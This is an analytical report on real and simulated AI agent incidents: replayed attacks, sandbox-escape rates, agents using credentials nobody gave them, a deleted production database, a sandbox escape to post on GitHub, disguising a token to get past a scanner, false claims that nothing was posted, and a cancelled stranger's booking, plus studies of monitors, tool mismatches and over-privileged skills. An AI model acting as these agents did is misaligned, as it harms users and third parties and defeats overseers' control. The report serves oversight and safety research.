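Allowing the model to quit had a far larger effect. Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, provided it gave a valid reason. In replays that started when the target disappeared, the model always quit within four turns. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. As with the scope reminder, the change worked best before the model had put much work into another route.

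The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 involved in the fourth incident might also have taken such an exit. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but the command for giving up did not work. Anthropic has not replayed that incident.

### Other models on the same transcripts

Anthropic then gave nine models the same three transcripts, cut just before the harmful actions, and sampled one turn from each. The table shows approximate shares of runs in which a model did not proceed.

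| Transcript | Model that produced it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

The two newer models look better overall, but the comparison favours any model other than the original, because each transcript was available to study only because the original model went ahead at that point. A model that goes ahead half the time might produce an incident in one run and nothing in the next, and researchers would replay only the first run.

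The replays can also be unfair to the newer models, which have to continue from actions they might never have taken. And the newer models' advantage doesn't hold on every transcript. On the research model's transcript, the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back in about 85% of runs, more often than Mythos 5.1 and far more often than Opus 5.

### Simulated scenarios

Full simulations do not reuse existing transcripts. Anthropic used an automated auditor, a language model that simulates the agent's environment and adapts it during the run to draw out misbehaviour.

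In the first scenario, the agent plays capture the flag on a simulated internet, and the only solution lies outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

In the second scenario, the agent does ordinary work instead of a hacking exercise. The work is in software engineering, data engineering and machine learning, or computer operations, and the agent cannot finish it without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. The third scenario is a simplified version of the OpenAI–Hugging Face attack. Its exploits are deliberately easy, so it tests willingness more than skill. The agent can also find a message board where other agents have left notes on how to carry out the attack.

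| Model | Severely harmful action in capture the flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to reward hack | – | – | 38% |

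Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in Anthropic's own chart. Mythos 5 stands out only in capture the flag. The newest models behave much better than Mythos 5 in that setting, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Some of that difference may reflect skill, since a weaker model may fail at harmful actions it is willing to attempt.

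Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but acted harmfully in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, so a good result in one scenario is weak evidence of a good result in the other. The assessment Anthropic published with Mythos 5 had the same problem earlier. It rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than most earlier Claude models', but in the capture-the-flag scenario Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

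The absolute rates probably overstate misbehaviour in ordinary use, because the auditor looks for it and each task pushes the agent towards it. Also, in every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful action, the model treated at least part of the scene as fake, a problem that no auditor can remove. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but assumed the people it met were bots or actors. Everything was in fact simulated, and some of the messages may have revealed this by reading like a language model's writing.

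Harmful actions are less worrying in a scene that the model correctly identifies as fake than against real people. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation. If a model cannot reliably tell simulations from reality, treating simulations as harmless is risky.

The 0% results for Hugging Face also call for some caution. The error range around the 38% figure, about 26% to 52%, is consistent with roughly 50 runs. If Anthropic ran the production models equally often, their true rate could still be as high as about 6%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a much lower rate could have led to incidents. Still, the gap between the production models and the variant is far too large to be chance, which supports the view that rewarding shortcuts in training can lead to attacks of this kind.

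### OpenAI's change of harness

OpenAI kept the task the same but replaced the short, generic prompts it uses for testing research models with the harness and system prompt from its products. This change produced the hundredfold reduction mentioned in the previous section. The system prompts in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

This effect is much larger than the one Anthropic got from strengthening the evidence of reality, and closer to the one it got from explicit instructions. But OpenAI does not name the models or give the rates behind the ratio, and it changed the harness and the prompt together, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. OpenAI says the tendency "can drop" this far, which may describe the best case rather than the average.

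Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough at OpenAI's scale. About 700 agents took part in the July intrusion. If they had acted independently, the reduction would have left about seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others used. But most joined after reading what others had posted, so with fewer agents posting, the attack might never have grown.

### The dispute over cause

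In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, which had led the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. The company saw no sign that any model had pursued a goal of its own.

A mistaken belief that the target was not real partly explains the research model's attacks. Its small chance of stopping fell to zero when the company had a fictitious name, and it always stopped when told plainly that the target was real. This explanation does not fit Opus 4.7, which already knew that the company was real. It fits Mythos 5 worst, because that model's actions barely changed when it became much more willing to say that the target might be real.

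In its September revision, Anthropic identifies two faults: biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify continuing) and recklessness (risking harm for the sake of the task). The replays support both, but recklessness explains more, because biased reasoning cannot account for the runs in which Mythos 5 conceded that the target might be real and went ahead anyway. The momentum effect also raises the possibility that the model sometimes chose a course first and found reasons for it afterward.

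Outside researchers disagree about how to describe such behaviour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, which covers the UK AI Security Institute's test, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it obscures the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, similarly thinks the agent in the OpenAI case did what it was asked to do, by cheating.

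The replays partly support Mitchell's description. Small changes that people could have made in advance, such as a working exit or a clear note about permission, ended the behaviour in most or all replays. But her description does not cover the sandbox scenario, in which nobody asked the agents to hack anything and several models tried to break out in about half of their runs or more. It also does not explain why the rates for models given the same hacking task ranged from 12% for Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5.

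Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour that goes far beyond what the developer intended, but not as a claim that the model has developed malicious goals. He also rejects the idea that OpenAI's agents simply did as they were told, because breaking into an outside firm's systems was clearly not an acceptable way to solve the exercise.

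This distinction fits the replays better than either side of the argument about obedience. The research model took an exit every time one was offered early enough, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to attack other companies for its own reasons. But a model that simply followed instructions would not have needed a second reminder of its scope. The evidence suggests that the models will do too much to finish a task, and that their settings made finishing it properly difficult or impossible. Removing either condition can prevent an attack, so it makes little sense to divide the blame between them.

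The models' dispositions also come partly from people's decisions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model on them only for accepting failure. Training for the second left out these tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

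The two versions differed in more than one way, so comparing them cannot show how much the missing tasks mattered. Anthropic later ran a more direct test, starting from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training. A language model graded biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10 (worst). The checkpoint averaged about 5.2 and the released model 4.1. A version trained further from that checkpoint with more of these alignment tasks averaged 2.8.

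Anthropic has not found a single root cause for the rest. One possible cause is that many training tasks use mock websites. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts, such as guessing passwords, on the grounds that the site was simulated. It was right, and may have learned to assume that a site was simulated whenever it was unsure. But these episodes became less common over time, so training does not seem to have rewarded them consistently.

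## Reports from everyday use

In ordinary programming and office work, agents also use credentials that nobody gave them, even when no one has asked them to break into anything. Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies whose staff try out new models, because the companies can read the transcripts. Customers' cases reach the public through the press or online complaints, usually without a transcript.

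### Anthropic's staff and their agents

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic gave its staff several unfinished versions and asked them to report anything surprising. It collected hundreds of observations and described a few in the model's system card. In one case, a user asked the model to open a pull request, a proposed change to a shared program, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model wasn't logged in. It searched for another way, found a misplaced access token on an internal system and used it instead of asking the user to log in. According to Anthropic, the model knew that the token belonged to a different user.

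In another case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer where it was running, and used it to ask a Slack bot its question in a public channel under its user's name. This is less serious than taking a stranger's token, because the model had deliberately been given broad permissions on that computer and the account belonged to its own user. The user might still have objected to the public message, even if they welcomed the search.

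The model also used an internal tool in a clearly unsupported way, for which it had to set an option whose name included the words DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED.

These reports led Anthropic to build new tests. Adding an instruction to check with the user when uncertain made Opus 4.6 noticeably safer in programming tasks. In tasks that used a graphical interface, the model kept improvising even when its instructions discouraged it. For example, when asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email using invented information and sent it.

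Anthropic reports that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it released only to selected customers, searched low-level data about running programs for credentials. In several cases the model inspected the programs' memory and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging, stored code and Anthropic's own models. Opus 4.6 had picked up tokens that people left exposed. Operators can prevent that by removing exposed tokens, but this does not protect credentials that an agent can read from a program that is using them properly.

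Anthropic counted "a few dozen" significant incidents in its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. Some involved no discovery. In one of these, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it took down every similar evaluation that anyone in the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Anthropic's monitoring also showed that the model tried to get around restrictions mostly when it lacked access that the task required, or when an outage or bug had broken its tools. When it had no credentials for Slack or GitHub, for example, it sometimes searched for them. OpenAI's training records and the ToolPrivBench experiments show the same pattern. Because the pattern also occurs in real work, it is less likely to be a product of artificial tasks.

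The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes further cases from the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, though the cases he quotes are about Mythos Preview. In one, a user asked the model to move code while the classifier that approves its commands was down. The model needed to install something and could not. Over about 70 exchanges, it tried roughly 25 ways around the block, finally trying to alter the user's personal settings files. That change could have allowed later sessions to bypass the checks too, which would break both the time limit and the tool limit in Cao and colleagues' definition of a task's boundary.

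According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card, Opus 4.7 took reckless actions less often than Opus 4.6 but more often than Mythos Preview. The later Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly, and Anthropic says its internal activity when it does so suggests that it is aware of doing something it shouldn't.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general internal use for 24 hours of alignment testing. The tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored use afterwards, partly because the automated auditor has trouble simulating very long sessions and partly because rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of transcripts. Everyday use provides long sessions and many transcripts, but it reveals problems only after the model has access to real systems.

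### A result posted to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when the company gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The report's best-known case occurred during an internal evaluation that was not a security test. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

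The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. Its sandbox was designed to block outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

The conflicting instructions make the model's attempt to publish understandable but don't excuse it, because the word "only" came from the operator, while the contest's rules were text in a document. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so this one may have forgotten the restriction. But forgetting cannot explain why it spent an hour getting past a barrier that enforced the same restriction.

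This case is unusually well documented in public. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting submissions cite it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was running on the same contest. The public record is enough to confirm that OpenAI's model published its result and that OpenAI closed the request too late to keep others from seeing it, though only OpenAI can explain how the model got out of the sandbox.

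In a second case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem and tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token. The model disguised the token and told the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access, added safeguards and then replayed some of the earlier situations. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one of the minor cases, the model found that a resource it had been using was gone. It began exploring other machines under its owner's account and tried to enter machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI could see no good reason for this. The consequences were minor partly because its attempts to enter the other employees' machines failed.

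### A deleted database

In 2026, the company PocketOS lost its production database, which held the live data its customers depend on. An agent in the programming tool Cursor was working on the staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes, when it found a service token and used it to delete the production data. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, lists the case as Incident 1469, and its *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the case as reported rather than established.

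The company lost live data because the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and that credential had enough access to destroy live data. The company would have lost only some test data if the credential had been limited to the staging copy, and nothing if the agent had stopped to ask before using it.

Even if the agent believed it was deleting a staging copy, which would make the deletion an honest mistake, using the token was a separate decision. An agent that logs in with a stray token and changes one harmless setting has made the same decision, but such cases rarely make the news. The public cases are therefore mostly those in which the token was powerful. Narrower tokens would limit the damage but wouldn't change how often agents use what they find, so they are a less complete remedy than the public cases make them seem.

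### The gym class

TechSpot reported that Andrew, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products, asked an agent to book him a place in a popular gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform for personal agents, with a Claude model. Without stealing a credential, it found a weakness in the booking software that let it reserve places well before the normal booking period opened, to Andrew's advantage.

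Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, so Andrew was now third. He asked it to undo the change, but it said it could not add the person back.

The early booking resembles the loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in an airline's booking policy. The cancellation is worse because an identifiable person lost their place. Andrew could hand over control of his own bookings, but he could not authorise anyone to cancel a stranger's. If he had knowingly asked for the cancellation, the case would be misuse rather than overreach.

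His question was also ambiguous. "Can you move me to the top?" may be a request or a question about what the software allows. The agent answered it by trying, and a test on live data has the same effect as a deliberate change. The missing access check let the agent reach the other person's reservation, and the agent treated it as something it was allowed to act on.

The account comes from Andrew and the agent's messages, and TechSpot quotes no confirmation from the gym or the software's maker. The agent may have misreported its actions, as agents sometimes do.

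| Case | Who reported it | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and another user's token | Anthropic | Short description in the system card |
| Mythos Preview and credentials in memory | Anthropic | Short descriptions in the system card |
| Mythos Preview and the code migration | Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz | Summary with rough counts of exchanges and methods |
| Posting to GitHub | OpenAI | OpenAI's account, the pull request and later entries citing it |
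| PocketOS deletion | AI Incident Database | Database entry based on public reports |
| Gym booking | The user, through TechSpot | His account and quoted messages from the agent |

### Asking the agent why

Users often ask an agent to explain itself after an incident, and the reply can read like a confession. For example, an agent that has deleted a database might write that it guessed when it should have checked. The transcript shows that it did not check, but the model produces the motive afterwards, in answer to a question that is probably also an accusation. An apology is a natural reply to an accusation, whether or not the reason given is true.

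To test whether an agent's confession contains anything new, one could give the transcript to a different model, tell it that it had been the agent, and ask the same question. If the second confession was as detailed and contrite as the first, the agent probably based its confession only on the transcript.

A model's excuses can also be unreliable. Anthropic describes an early version of Mythos Preview that was told to take only read-only actions but needed information it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub. It wrote a command that would have posted the comment while printing a message that nothing had been posted. When the harness blocked the command, the model said it had been an accident. The model wrote the false message before anyone had objected, so that message is much better evidence of its intent than the later explanation.

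In Anthropic's replays, too, what Opus 4.7 said about its permission depended on how the question was put.

### METR's catalogue

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, METR's president told a subcommittee in September 2026 that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done. METR has tried to collect this information in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The catalogue's sources do not include the incident reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published in the summer, so the count seems to predate them.

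| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

METR believes most of the 24 incidents from public documents happened in real use. It attributes 13 of the 21 system-card incidents to Mythos Preview, seven to Opus 4.7 and one to Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz discusses seven examples from the Opus 4.7 card, all about Mythos Preview. If these are the same seven, METR attributed them to Opus 4.7 because they appeared in its card, and the count is not evidence of how Opus 4.7 behaves.

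METR's *Progress Report* (2026) scores each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers staying within the task's bounds, and the highest covers resisting an active investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier.

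Within a tier, the overreach score depends on how hard the action would have been for a human. This suits METR's purpose, which was to judge whether agents could set up and run copies of themselves without permission, but the score is a poor measure of harm. Deleting a company's database with a token found in a file takes almost no skill, so it could rank below a clever sandbox escape that damaged nothing.

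The word "knowingly" is also hard to apply because the grader has to infer what the agent knew from a transcript or, for many public cases, from a few sentences. METR warns that thin descriptions make grading harder. The grader is also a Claude model, and about half of the incidents come from Anthropic's documents about Claude. Grading the same cases with another company's model would show whether this affects the results.

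Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This conclusion covers only the catalogued incidents, and an incident in which the agent successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

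### Press reports and user complaints

The AI Incident Database covers harm from every kind of AI and relies on public reports. From February to April 2026 it added 109 incidents, many of which had happened earlier. Atherton, who reviewed the additions, classified 22 as fraud with faked media and seven (6%) as failures of agents and workflow software. Those seven include the deletion at PocketOS, a Claude Code agent's deletion of another company's production database, and an agent's alleged deletion of a folder containing 15 years of family photographs while it was tidying a desktop.

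As Atherton describes them, most of these cases involve an agent doing damage with access it already had. They are useful evidence that agents damage real systems, but weaker evidence about unanticipated tool use, which a short press report may omit. Atherton also points out that the public record captures only a fraction of what happens.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 complaints from individual users, taken from public forums. The project describes them as reports, "not verified events". A language model sorted the complaints, labelling 237 as unauthorised access and 49 as credential misuse. A complaint can carry both labels.

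A user's complaint may leave out the instruction that caused the trouble, and a user who has lost files has a reason to blame the agent. Each complaint is unconfirmed until somebody produces a transcript or log. Together, complaints can still suggest what to look for, but they cannot show that 1.4% of agents' misbehaviour involves credentials, because users report what they notice, and a token used without permission is easier to miss than a deleted folder.

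### Why there is no rate

Even if the number of tasks that agents performed were known, the 44 incidents could not give a meaningful rate per task, because they are a selected sample. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the most interesting ones. For the other incidents, it relied on what companies had noticed and chosen to publish. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

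Later reports suggest that a great deal was missing. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. In another case, OpenAI's agents turned an old German-language wiki into a message board. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) says OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

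Uneven disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies, because a company that published nothing would show no incidents. Anthropic supplied 21 of the catalogue's 24 public incidents, and none came from public documents by Google or Meta, although METR's assessment covered both. This is probably because Anthropic publishes long system cards with a section on internal use.

Outsiders can collect some evidence without a company's cooperation. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* documents traces that agents leave on the public internet. In October 2026, for instance, a volunteer described agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that had tried to get past websites' registration and bot checks during benchmark runs, apparently without success. The model and operator behind another set of traces are unknown. Outside observers can see what an agent did, but without its instructions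 they often cannot tell whether it was within scope.

The nearest thing to a rate comes from Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview inside the company. It gives upper limits as shares of completions, meaning single outputs from the model:

| Behaviour | Share of completions |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction | Under 0.01% |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% |
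| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% |
| Putting confidential material on pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% |

A task can take hundreds of completions, so the share of tasks affected may be much higher than 0.01%. Suppose every task takes 200 completions and 0.01% of completions contain an attempt to get around a restriction. About one task in 50 would be affected if the attempts were scattered at random, but only one in 1,000 if they came in bursts of 20, as they might when an agent keeps trying one workaround after another. Anthropic's figures do not show which case is closer to what happens.

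Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions to download helpful data in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Training tasks differ from office work, so these rates can't substitute for figures from everyday use.

The internal figures also depend on what the monitor detected. Anthropic says the attempts it detected were never subtle, which may be partly because unsubtle attempts are easier to detect. For Opus 4.6, the monitor read only about 10% of the model's actions, and Anthropic published no rate. If it sampled actions independently at random, it would have had a 10% chance of reading a one-action incident, such as a single use of a stray token, and a 65% chance of reading at least part of a ten-action incident.

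No comparable figure exists for customers. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined a large sample of conversations from Claude's website and app, but only ones that users had rated or its filters had flagged. The seven types of problem it reported include invented facts and false claims of finished work, but not the use of credentials or tools that nobody had provided.

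## Described and actual capabilities compared

Before running an agent, an operator can read the descriptions of its tools, check its permissions and look up the model's results in its developer's tests. All three can mislead, because a tool's code may do something its description omits, an agent usually holds more permissions than its task needs, and a model may behave differently outside the tests.

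### Tool descriptions and code

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. The model chooses tools based on their descriptions, without seeing their code, and the protocol doesn't check that the descriptions match the code.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They define a tool T as inconsistent if

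(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ is the tool's function, and Ψ is its effects on its surroundings, such as changing a file or sending data elsewhere. Both are compared between the tool's description (the "claim") and its code (the "act"). The functions must match exactly, so describing a function that the code lacks counts as an inconsistency. Effects are inconsistent only if the description omits one that the code has.

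The researchers' program collected each tool's main function, the functions it calls and any sensitive operations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared this code with the tool's description twice, judging once whether they were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent, because the wording of the question biases the answer. A third prompt settled disagreements. On real tools that people had labelled, the consistency prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies. The inconsistency prompt found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged matched their descriptions.

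There was no description at all for 2,170 tools. The program flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030 (11.2%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Shi and colleagues also checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand. Applying the error rates from that check to all the tools gives a somewhat higher estimate:

| Program's verdict | Tools | Errors in the hand check | Estimated number inconsistent |
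|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 1,907 | 8 of 200 | 1,831 |
| Consistent | 15,123 | 5 of 200 | 378 |
| **Total** | 17,030 | | 2,209 (13%) |

The 13% is uncertain because it depends on just five missed cases. If it is roughly right, the program finds about 83% of inconsistent tools. Shi and colleagues report 97%, but that figure comes from a sample in which half the tools were flagged, which gives missed cases too little weight.

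The most common fault, in 35% of flagged tools, was a description that overstated what the tool could do. Often the tool simply fails, but the overstatement is dangerous when the missing function is a safeguard. One tool was described as asking the user to approve each order on a financial exchange, but its code submitted orders without asking. In about a quarter of flagged tools, the main fault was undeclared side effects. One tool was supposed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service.

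*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered more servers in less detail. Its program, MCPDiff, used language models to summarise the functions in each server's code and the features listed in its documentation, then measured how well the two sets of summaries matched. Of 10,240 servers, 5,303 matched fully and another 3,544 matched by at least 80%. The other 1,393 (13.6%) matched by less than 80%. One server for a financial service had undocumented functions for placing and cancelling orders.

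The two studies' rates for servers, 35% and 13.6%, measure different things. Shi and colleagues count a server if any one of its tools is inconsistent, whereas Li and colleagues apply a threshold to the whole server and ignore functions that are described but don't exist. MCPDiff also relies on general documentation, such as the readme file, which may omit a function that the tool descriptions mention. Its result is therefore better evidence about what a person would learn before installing a server than about the information the model receives.

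Neither study ran the tools, and both cover published servers rather than those that agents use most. Li and colleagues found that severe mismatches largely disappear among highly popular servers. Even so, an agent can exceed its intended access without searching for other resources. In the sales report example, the operator described the database connection as read-only. If its code accepted changes, an agent could alter sales records while using the tool for its described purpose.

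### Permissions needed and permissions held

An agent can have far more access than its task requires even when the descriptions are accurate. Li's supercomputer agents are one example, because the system checks access against the user's account and has no record of the task.

People have practical reasons for granting broad access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The user next asks it to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the task after that may involve another repository. A permission set that covers all three tasks gives the assistant more access than any one of them needs.

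Skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job, add to the problem. A skill runs with whatever access the agent already has. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that records periods of concentrated work. A user might ask it for a chart of the past week, which requires only reading local records. But the skill also instructs the agent to collect network settings and the user's command history, and to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram.

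Wu and colleagues' program searches for such cases by mapping the actions in a skill's instructions and code, picking out those that do not fit the skill's stated purpose, and generating user requests that could trigger them. An action is over-privileged if the request does not authorise it, or if the task still succeeds without it. Both tests are needed. If payroll were the only source for the missing regions in the sales report, the report could not be finished without the payroll token, so using the token would pass the second test but fail the first.

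The program confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%). People who reviewed a sample of these agreed with about 94% of the verdicts. The written instructions caused at least some of the excess in 5,541 of the skills, and the code did in 1,498, so a scanner that reads only scripts would miss most cases. The excessive actions appeared in 7,033 of 16,743 generated requests (42%), but this rate doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use, because the program wrote the requests to test suspicious actions. Some of the 6,590 skills may do no harm, since running an unnecessary command is enough to fail the second test.

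Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined what a skill could do rather than what a particular request needs. They had Claude models read 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and also ran the skills in a sandbox. They found evidence that half the skills could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access credentials. Only about one in twelve used a shell when run, because a single session uses only a few of the actions a skill can take. A short trial is therefore weak evidence that a skill lacks an ability.

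A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but the list does not restrict the skill. In at least one major agent, the list only removes the confirmation prompts for those tools. Among the 6,061 skills whose settings the researchers could parse, 770 had a list. Of those lists, 457 (59%) left out at least one kind of ability and 166 (22%) matched the skill's contents. The format also has no way to declare access to credentials, the resource behind many of the incidents described earlier.

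Screening for malicious skills would not close this gap. Pandey and colleagues rated each skill's exposure by how far its abilities reach. Of the 1,621 skills they rated high or critical, they judged 1,306 (81%) benign. They have not published an error rate for their malicious verdicts, though a full reading of 140 skills judged benign found no missed threats.

Models are also unreliable at working out beforehand which permissions a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes AuthBench, a test of ten advanced models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models granted unnecessary access and withheld access that the tasks required.

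### Test results and test conditions

Developers often publish a model's capabilities as a score on a set of tasks, but that score also depends on how they ran the test. The harness determines what the model sees and how it can recover from errors. A time limit stops slow attempts, and a token budget caps how much text the model can process. (Tokens here are fragments of text, not access tokens.) The available tools determine which solutions are possible.

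Suppose an agent attempts 100 programming tasks. It solves 40 within an hour, another 25 if it has four hours, and another 15 if it can also install software. The developer could truthfully report a score of 40%, 65% or 80% for the same model. An operator who sees only the 40% score and runs the agent overnight with an open network connection would badly underestimate what it can do.

Ma and colleagues measured an effect of this kind when testing ARGUS, their system for stopping agents from skipping protective steps. One version blocked the unprotected operation and told the agent so, while the other also helped the agent find a safe way to continue. When services failed, the share of runs in which DeepSeek Flash finished the task with its protection intact was 22.2 percentage points higher with this help. The benefit varied between models.

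Harnesses can also hide a model's ability. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed most of the Authorization Drift Benchmark's tasks in the harness that separates planning from execution, so anyone who had tested it only there would have greatly underestimated it. A high score shows that a model can do something under at least one set of conditions, but a model with a low score might still succeed with more time or better tools. For example, the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed its agents affected how many joined the message board before the Hugging Face attack.

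Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's abilities from the opportunities its environment gives it. When a misconfiguration gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during Anthropic's tests, its abilities stayed the same, but it gained the opportunity to publish a malicious package. A developer that tests a model in a closed network learns little about what the model would do with that opportunity.

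Tests of how a model tends to behave also depend on their conditions, but a low score cannot be treated as a minimum in the same way, because a change of setting can move the result in either direction. Qu and colleagues compared four programming harnesses and found that stating the authorised scope in the prompt changed what their test measured, because an agent could match its actions to the text instead of working out the boundary itself. Changing the underlying model detectably changed the rate of overeager actions in three of the four harnesses, by up to 15.9 percentage points. A result for a model in one harness may therefore not hold in another.

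Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audit did not detect misalignment as severe as that seen in its 2026 incidents, although earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning. Anthropic says the audit missed the more severe misalignment because none of its tests had combined an unsolvable hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether the environment was real.

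This explanation is plausible, since Mythos 5 often acted harmfully once Anthropic built such a test. But Anthropic knew which conditions to combine only because they had already occurred together in an incident. It has added the test to its pre-release checks and expects other gaps to remain.

A model's description of its own conduct cannot replace tests of that conduct. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then found reasons to engage in it during a business simulation.

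### What developers disclose

Operators can account for test conditions only if developers publish both the conditions and the results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what was public at the end of 2025 about 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

| Information about the agent | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
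| System card specific to the agent | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
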